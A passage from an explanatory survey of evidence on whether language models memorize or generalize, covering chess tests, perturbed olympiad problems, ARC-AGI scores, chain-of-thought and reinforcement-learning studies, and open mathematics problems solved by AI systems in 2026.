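The levels correspond roughly to memorization, interpolation and compositional generalization. A model can recall a good move in a common opening. In an unseen but ordinary position, it can adapt a move from similar positions. When the pieces are placed randomly, it mostly has to work from the rules. The match is imperfect because a model might also calculate its move in a familiar opening.

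Each model received the position as a line of text and had to name the best move without tools. The researchers used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, to measure the move's *centipawn loss*, which is how much it worsens the player's position in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave every illegal move that maximum.

| Share of illegal moves | Common openings | Unseen but ordinary | Random placements |
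|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest reasoning setting | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning setting | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

The GPT-5 figures are for moves written as a start square and an end square, such as e2e4, and the other figures are for standard chess notation. Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence because the rules are the same in every position. A player who knows the rules might choose worse moves in an unfamiliar position but should still choose legal ones.

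More reasoning cut GPT-5's average centipawn loss by 77% in common openings, 85% in unseen but ordinary positions and 65% in random placements. Because the percentage reduction was smallest in random placements, the ratio of the loss there to the loss in openings went from about 16 to about 25. GPT-5 also wrote about five times as much in random placements as in openings, so its relative gain per token was much lower there. Pleiss and colleagues take this as a sign that written reasoning mainly makes better use of memorized knowledge.

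That conclusion is too strong for the data. The gap shrank by almost two thirds in absolute terms, from roughly 800 centipawns to 290. Illegal moves fell from 65% to 12.4%, as we would expect if reasoning helped the model apply the rules. Random placements may also require any player to calculate more. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network built for chess, made no illegal moves, but its average loss ranged from 4 centipawns at one level to 54 at another.

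The researchers also report several problems with the comparison, including how often the player to move was in check: 54% of random placements, compared with 0.4% of common openings and 3.4% of unseen but ordinary positions. A player in check must get out of it immediately, which makes most normally legal moves illegal. Positions with a check accounted for 57 to 97% of illegal moves in random placements, depending on the model. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal move in 21.9% of the random placements where it was in check and in only 0.9% of the others.

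This points to a narrower failure than not knowing the rules. A model that has learned how each piece moves, but does not reliably look for checks, will almost always play legal moves in openings, where checks are rare. Training examples therefore seldom contradict this shortcut. Missed checks explain only part of the failure, because even among positions without a check, every model made more illegal moves in random placements than in ordinary positions. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 32.7% to 51.7%.

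Claude's figure of 72% also partly reflects the test's settings. The researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and Claude reached this limit on 200 of the 500 random placements because it wrote out its reasoning, although the instructions asked only for a move and a short explanation. Excluding the truncated answers, its rate was 54.3%. The text encoding of a random board may also be harder for a model to read than that of a familiar board.

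All these models date from before March 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones. All except GPT-5 with moderate reasoning also ran at settings that people would not choose for a hard problem.

### Olympiad problems with hidden weak spots

School problems have become too easy to reveal much about the leading models. In their proposal for the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues apply the template method to competition mathematics. AIMO stands for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. The organizers planned to use 180 problems, half of them never published online. Each template comes with a program that computes the right answer for new values. In one geometry problem, the inputs are the lengths of a triangle's three sides, and it takes seven steps to calculate the length of another segment from them.

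The organizers can change a problem's numbers, reword it, rename its variables, add irrelevant information or typos, or remove a condition so that no answer exists. The proposal gives examples of how accuracy changed.

| Model | Change to the problem | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | New wording | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Experts' edits that keep the answer | 70% | 20% |
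| Qwen3.5 | New names | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | A condition removed, so no answer exists | 100% | 10% |

Each row covers a single problem, and the organizers picked these cases to show that large drops occur, so we can't infer from them how common such drops are. Some of the drops could also be due to chance. If each percentage came from ten attempts, a fall from six correct answers to three would not be surprising. Unlike the other rows, the last one tests whether a model notices that a condition is missing, which it may fail to do even if it knows how to solve the original problem.

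The contest tests whether a model's internal activity can be used to predict such weak spots. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, and must predict whether the model will still be right on most of the changed versions. Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. A classifier that uses the activity at the last token of the problem was right 58% of the time, and one that uses the model's confidence while it reasons was right 69% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the results varied by about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the first method was barely better than guessing. If better methods succeed, they would connect research on circuits with research on behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which have mostly been separate so far. The organizers scheduled the final ranking for 1 December 2026 and a workshop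 for later that month.

### Harder, or only less familiar?

The main objection to all these tests is that altered tasks may be harder, and that people do worse on them too. Wu and colleagues accept that this is hard to rule out. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average than sums in base 10, and base 11 has an extra digit to learn. Another of their tasks was to name a note from a famous melody in an unusual key. Musicians often do this by recalling the note in the usual key and then shifting it, which takes two steps instead of one. The task is also harder for a model that does this, although needing the extra step suggests that the model's knowledge is tied to the usual key.

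Comparing altered tasks with each other is one way to answer the objection. All four models that Wu and colleagues tested did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Difficulty alone does not predict that order, since base 16 has six more digits than base 10. The shift ciphers give a similar comparison. Shifts of 12 and 13 require the same work, but o1-preview did better with 13, the more common shift, on messages with less likely answers.

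Another way is to measure the difficulty and allow for it, as Długosz and colleagues did with the size of the numbers. The objection was partly right in that study. It also partly holds in the chess study, where checks explain many of the illegal moves but not all of the increase.

The comparison with people is less settled. Wu and colleagues only hypothesize that people can handle unfamiliar conditions if they have enough time. Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on their positions either, but they cite an experiment in which chess players detected checks on boards that showed the pieces as letters instead of the usual symbols. The players became slower but still made errors less than 1% of the time. Detecting checks is much simpler than finding a move on a random board.

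Reasoning models, like people, sometimes take longer on unfamiliar tasks but stay accurate. When o1-preview formed acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first, it was almost as accurate but used far more tokens. If slower, accurate work is evidence that people have a general rule, it should also be evidence that models have one. In random chess positions, however, GPT-5 took more time and still made errors.

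### ARC-AGI: puzzles that each have their own rule

The ARC-AGI tests, which began with Chollet's ARC puzzles, do not alter a familiar task. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver has to work it out. The first two versions show a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and ask for the result on a new grid. The third, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions and no stated goal. The organization behind the tests, ARC Prize, lists these scores for some of the leading models of 2026:

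| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. Part of the later rise in scores came from changes to the test set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. With these two settings, GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up.

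GPT-6 Astra's score also depended on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to write, and 99.9% when it also kept its hidden reasoning. A model can therefore score low on an unfamiliar task because it lost information it had already found, rather than because it could not work out the rule.

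These games also allow a comparison with people, which the chess study lacks. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In a run that kept its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Trying moves at random would take far more. Astra also wrote down the rules of a game in shorthand in its notes and used them to plan, for example by listing which parts of a mechanism to extend or shorten, and in what order.

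Memorized answers cannot explain these results, and similarity to earlier games is unlikely to explain such efficient play, since the player has to discover what each action does. The results are strong evidence that current models can work out an unfamiliar rule and apply it over many steps. However, the games are all of one general type, with public examples for practice, fixed mechanics and a definite goal. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world.

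Smaller systems have made similar progress with suitable tools. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest, whose entries must run offline. The winner scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one entry, which used a compressed open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another copy revised the results. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2. For the games, it recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files, and scored 75.56% without training on the test games.

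A program that turns one grid into another applies its rule exactly, so a system of this kind does not need the network to carry out every step reliably. The network still has to generate the right program, the ability that Chollet placed near the top of his ladder in 2023. It might do this partly by relying on similar programs in its training data. But unlike a model that names a chess move straight away, the system can test a program on the puzzle's examples, which can expose a wrong guess before it submits an answer.

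## Reasoning in written steps and reinforcement learning

Reasoning models, such as those that did best on the ARC-AGI games, are trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. A reasoning model might do better because writing helps it apply what it had already learned, or because reinforcement learning taught it something new.

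### Why written steps might help

Suppose a task applies five operations in a row, each taken from a set of 20, which allows 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible chains. A model that answers in one step, by similarity to its training examples, would need examples spread across many of these chains, but a model that writes down each intermediate result only needs to learn the 20 operations and how to apply the next one to its last result. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) argues more generally that learning every composite task from scratch is infeasible because the number of such tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps.

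Writing out steps gets around the limit of a fixed number of layers, and it also lets a model reuse facts it has stored. Wang and colleagues' small transformer failed on some two-step questions because its upper layers had no copy of the second fact. If a model first writes "Barack's wife is Michelle", its next pass starts from "Michelle", and the copy of the second fact in the lower layers should be enough. A model can also reread a written step and correct it before going on.

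None of this guarantees composition. A model could choose its steps by imitating worked solutions to similar problems, and might then fail on a new combination of steps even if it can perform each one.

### Withheld combinations of two operations

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this with transformers trained from scratch on strings of letters. One operation, "rotate", moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, "shift", moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

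| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Written reasoning correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except shift–shift | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except rotate–rotate | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift only | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the models wrote the steps in the order they had learned. They still got the right answer because the order doesn't affect the result. APPLE becomes CCYRN either way. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the written steps reproduce patterns from training and only look like reasoning.

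The results in the table support that conclusion for these models. But Uselis and colleagues found that variety of combinations matters most, and two operations allow only four combinations, so even the broadest training set contained just three. The paper reports scores of 0% on tests with an operation that never appeared in training. Those scores are not very informative, because nothing in the data showed what the missing operation does. Further training quickly fixed the failures, even though examples of the missing combination made up only about 0.015% of the data. A lookup table would have needed every example, so the models must have had parts they could reuse.

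Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected loss on test problems:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × D + B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. D measures the difference between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. For a withheld combination D is 1, so the upper bound on the loss is at least 2B, which is more than the largest possible loss. The bound therefore does not predict failure, since a system that makes no errors, such as a pocket calculator, also satisfies it.

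After training on strings of four letters, the models also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Two larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the same tasks. All of these models learned the tasks by imitating worked examples, without reinforcement learning.

### The Tower of Hanoi and the reported collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested full-size reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging blocks, and getting actors and their agents across a river.

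On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both scored zero on hard ones. With reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks and almost never with eight. As puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made no real difference.

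Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test had confused reasoning with typing. At about ten tokens per move, the full answer soon exceeds the limit of 64,000 tokens:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Lawsen also pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and that the study had marked models wrong for not solving those cases.

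Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks, but the collapse remained. Models already failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. On the tower with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40. In a corrected reply, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the token limit and suggests that models cut their answers short. That may explain some incomplete lists, but it cannot explain a wrong move near the beginning.

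*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model began to fail at around eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. Yet it reliably solved river puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of crossings work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

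Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and in a few informal trials they nearly always succeeded. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because such programs are common in textbooks and a model could have memorized one. The trials do show that a model can produce the procedure without being able to carry it out step by step.

Small errors could plausibly explain the failures. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), researchers numbered the disks in random order to rule out memorized solutions, and found that the fall in accuracy was consistent with small random errors building up. The error rate per move must also rise as the puzzle grows. If it stayed the same, a model that solves five disks 98% of the time should solve eight about 85% of the time, but Claude did far worse.

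If so, giving the model a fresh start at each move should help. *LEAD* (2026) describes prompts that do this by showing the model one position from the middle of the puzzle and telling it not to solve the rest. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that split the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into small steps and completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. To have even a 50% chance of doing so, a system must average fewer than one uncorrected error per 1.5 million moves.

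### Harder instances, combined skills and new strategies

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests three kinds of generalization separately, using competition-style mathematics problems generated from 40 templates. *Exploratory* problems are harder instances of a familiar type. *Compositional* problems combine two skills that the model practised separately. *Transformative* problems make the familiar method impractical.

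One compositional problem is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The model has practised finding common divisors of whole numbers and finding roots of polynomials. Here it has to factor the two expressions into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), which shows that the answer is x² + 1.

In one transformative problem, the task is to count the words of length n that can be formed from n − 1 copies each of three letters. In training, the model counted such words case by case. A quicker method is to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter, so for n = 5 the answer is 243 − 3 = 240.

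Sun and colleagues first tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. Accuracy was near 100% on the easiest problems and almost zero on the hardest. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes reached the right answer and then rejected it, as it did in about 38% of its wrong responses at the easiest level. When it had to find the rank of a matrix, calculation made up less of its text, and guesses made up more, as the matrices grew.

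They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each test.

| Type of test | Effect of training on the unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|
| Exploratory | +53 percentage points on logic puzzles, +8 on geometry |
| Compositional | None for common divisors with polynomial roots; +15 points at best |
| Transformative | Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings |

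On one transformative task, the model scored 70% before training and 30 points lower afterward. Training on the familiar method had apparently made it less likely to use another.

Later small models do better, though their scores are not directly comparable. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) tests a 7-billion-parameter model and counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts is right. The model solved 72% of exploratory problems and 56 to 60% of compositional ones. Of 100 transformative problems, it solved 42 before the extra training, and every version failed on 34. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), OLMo3-7B solved 39 to 45% of held-out problems within 64 attempts, but its training included other problems of the same unfamiliar kinds.

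The leading models have improved far more. Enterprise DNA reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, a year after the top models scored near zero on the same competition. MathArena ran the test shortly after the contest, so the problems were new. Unlike OMEGA, the contest does not test combining skills separately from finding new strategies, but its problems are much harder than most of OMEGA's templates.

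### Pass@k and the case against new skills

Counting a problem as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds is called *pass@k*, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

At q = 2%, pass@1 is 2%, pass@64 is 73% and pass@256 is 99%. To estimate pass@k, researchers generate n answers, count the c correct ones and work out how often a random selection of k would include a correct one:

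pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct answers out of ten, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

A high k shows which problems a model can solve at all, even if it rarely does. This matters because training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. In this invented example, a model is tested on two problems before and after reinforcement learning:

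| | Success per attempt on problem A | Success per attempt on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k, but their base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

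A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so a correct answer may be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model already assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they analyzed only two competition problems.

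By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, raised pass@k at every k, so comparing pass@k before and after training can detect new abilities.

Two later experiments support the finding of Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts, the base model solved all 29, and about 24% of its individual attempts succeeded. Much of the gain from short training came from better formatting, although longer training modestly improved reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points, but the base model scored higher at pass@64. It calls this result decisive, which is too strong a claim for one model tested on one set of problems.

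### The case for new compositions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that such tests use the wrong problems, because the base models could already solve them. They invented functions that transform strings, for example by reversing them, and gave the functions uninformative names such as func_16. They first trained the model on each function with its definition shown, then hid the definitions and asked for the output of nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x), 3).

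Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to nest them. After the researchers added some problems with two nested functions, its accuracy also rose sharply on problems with deeper nesting than it had seen in training. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

According to a walk-through of *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, the base model caught up at high k on single functions and, to a lesser extent, on pairs, as Yue and colleagues would expect. It stayed well behind on three or more functions. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target (such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99), but only if the model had already learned the basic skills for Countdown.

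*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* provides a stricter check because the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data. They trained a small transformer to rewrite strings of symbols. After reinforcement learning, it solved held-out problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts.

### New, or only very unlikely before?

The two sides conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so no solution is strictly absent from a base model. What training can change is how likely it is. Suppose a base model gets each step right half the time, and reinforcement learning raises this to 95%:

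| Steps | Base model, one attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Trained model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 22% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 36% |

When training makes a model better at single steps, the improvement looks like a new ability on 20-step problems, even though on two-step problems it seems only to make existing solutions more likely. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build long solutions it could not produce before. But better single steps cannot be the whole explanation, because practising functions one at a time did not teach Yuan and colleagues' model to nest them.

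Several studies suggest that a model needs some examples of combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve chains of algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems improved the model if its earlier training had included two-problem chains, but not otherwise, even though the model could solve each problem on its own. The paper describes this finding as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

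The difference may depend on whether the model ever earns a reward. If a correct solution has a one-in-a-million chance, eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems will produce 0.008 successes on average, so training will almost certainly have nothing to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which a model is more likely to solve by chance.

*Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems into pairs, so that the answer to one became an input to the other. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practice on combined tasks helps with the separate skills more than practice on the separate skills helps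 with combined tasks. This is consistent with the OMEGA results, in which models practised their skills only separately.

The training method matters as well as the examples. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) found that models trained to imitate answers overfitted the combinations common in training, and that rewarding correct final answers worked better on new ones. The results can still be uneven. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown learned to build expressions with new shapes, but remained weak on those with most of the operations nested on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

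Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. It shows that reinforcement learning can teach new compositions, but not how much reinforcement learning contributes to the leading models' ability.

### What the weights supply and what extra computation adds

The trained weights supply the steps and determine which one the model is likely to try next. Computation at answer time lets the model apply those steps many times, try alternatives and check the results. Extra attempts help only if the weights give the model a realistic chance of producing a correct solution. On one family of OMEGA problems, allowing up to 32 attempts brought leading models close to 100% accuracy at the easier levels, but the models still scored zero at the hardest.

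Pass@64 counts a problem as solved even if only one of the 64 answers is right, which is of little use to someone who cannot tell which one it is. Software tests or a proof checker can pick out the right answer. Where neither exists, reinforcement learning is more valuable than pass@k suggests, because it moves the search into training, where the answers are known. For example, the base model needed up to 64 attempts to solve each of the 29 school problems, while the trained model needed one.

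Composition can also happen partly outside the network. In the million-step task, a surrounding program divided up the work, so the model never had to keep track of the whole solution. Such a system can solve a problem far longer than any in its training data even if the network handles each step by recall or interpolation, as long as every step is familiar enough for the network to get right.

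## What newly solved open problems show

A model cannot recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. When AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics and computer science in autumn 2026, they therefore gave strong evidence that they do more than repeat what they memorized. This reasoning holds only if the problems were still unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found published solutions. The 2026 results below are new, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has confirmed the main ones.

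A solution to an open problem can be new even if it only combines known ideas. To judge what the systems contributed, we have to compare each proof with what mathematicians already knew.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two of n places, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. After decades without a substantial improvement, researchers hypothesized that no method could lower either exponent, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

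*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both hypotheses, which had ruled out any reduction in the exponent, however small. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. The practical saving is negligible. For a billion numbers, n² is less than 2% larger than n^1.9992, and the new method also has enormous constant factors.

An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm in a single session, writing 16 million tokens without human input. An employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. It developed a fast algorithm for that problem instead. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the result. Most of the ingredients were decades old:

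| Ingredient | Origin | Role in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a small identity recursively | Strassen, 1969 | Multiplies large matrices with fewer multiplications |
| An identity that computes two small matrix products at once | Schönhage, 1981 | Takes the place of Strassen's identity |
| A recursive method for long, thin matrices | Coppersmith, 1982 | Fits the shape of the matrices in this problem |
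| Translations of 3SUM and shortest paths into a matrix problem | Research on hard problems, mostly since 2010 | Carries the speed-up over to both problems |
| Skipping every branch of the recursion that no wanted entry needs | New | Brings the cost below the size of the full product |

The matrix problem is to compute only some of the entries in the product of an N × D matrix and a D × N matrix. If D is 100, the translation requires about a tenth of the N² entries. Each entry takes 100 multiplications, so computing them separately takes about 10N² multiplications. The older fast methods compute the whole product in slightly more than N² operations. The new algorithm needs about 0.75N², ignoring constant factors, but the theorem applies only when N is at least 10³⁶.

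Skipping unneeded work is a standard idea in programming, but it was difficult to prove that it saves enough here. Each entry depends on one endpoint of the recursion that no other entry uses, but it shares all its other endpoints with many entries, so the wanted entries together need relatively few endpoints. This depends on special properties of Schönhage's identity. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. The model therefore did more than combine familiar parts in an obvious way, though it added only one main idea.

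Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, likewise say the key step modifies techniques by Schönhage and Coppersmith. The following month they found a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and extended it to sums of five or any larger odd number of terms, which the first algorithm could not handle.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

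This conjecture from the late 2000s concerns functions that turn a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1 by adding up terms, each involving at most d bits. It says that if the function's value varies, then some single bit must have a noticeable influence on it, however long the string is. An example from PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) is

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

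Flipping x₄ always changes the result by 0.5, while flipping x₁ changes it by 0.2 and only when x₂ is 1.

A quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a function of this type, with d at most twice the number of times the computer reads the input. An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum computer by reading the most influential bit, then the next, until the answer is nearly certain. The theorem therefore implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

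The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its research system on a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) divide the proof into four main steps and relate each to earlier research, including a conjecture by Lovett and Zhang and a lemma by Reimer. They told PSI that the proof extends several lines of work and brings everything together "in a rather magical way". In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) thinks people would very likely have proved it given some more years.

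### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ operations. By 2026, researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI proved in October that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and in November that this is the lowest possible.

The first half needed a new route. According to *Matrix Multiplication*, an online summary of the problem from August 2026, even broad generalizations of the leading method could not get below about 2.3078. OpenAI started from the multiplication of polynomials. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a more explicit version. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂ and so on up to P_(c+1). We multiply A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, then shift the results and add them:

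A(P₁ − zP₂) + zA(P₂ − zP₃) + … + z^(c−1)A(P_c − zP_(c+1)) = AP₁ − z^c AP_(c+1).

The middle terms cancel. If c is large enough, AP₁ occupies the low powers of z, where we can read it off, and the other products then follow one by one. So c multiplications give c + 1 products. This saves nothing by itself, because the differences are longer than the original polynomials. But a large c also leaves a gap of unused powers between the two remaining terms. Pass, generalizing a step in OpenAI's proof, fits part of another product into the gap. Repeating the trick in many variables gives a method for multiplying matrices with any exponent above

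(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

At c = 10 this is 2.367, just below the old record. At c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

Sums with cancelling terms are textbook algebra, and OpenAI's proof fitted its polynomial step into a framework Strassen published in 1988. Like the 3SUM algorithm, the achievable half of the result therefore uses a new technique within a known framework.

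The proof that no lower exponent is possible looks more original. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that earlier lower bounds had improved on n² only by a constant factor. The new proof starts by assuming that some algorithm beats 9/4, then uses that algorithm to repeatedly shrink networks that test whether all the items in a list are different, until they are smaller than a separate theorem allows. It introduces "sphere tensors" (tensors are arrays of numbers that generalize matrices) and a "price" for tensors that behaves like a distance. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the separate theorem was also new and that OpenAI's staff overlooked its importance until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

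Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had not expected any proof of an exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. Of the results described here, this one is the most likely to contain new concepts. But as of 30 November, Maier knew of no public assessment by a specialist, and experts may yet trace more of its ideas to earlier work. Whether a concept is new is also a matter of degree, since mathematicians build every new definition out of older ones.

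### Search and proof checking

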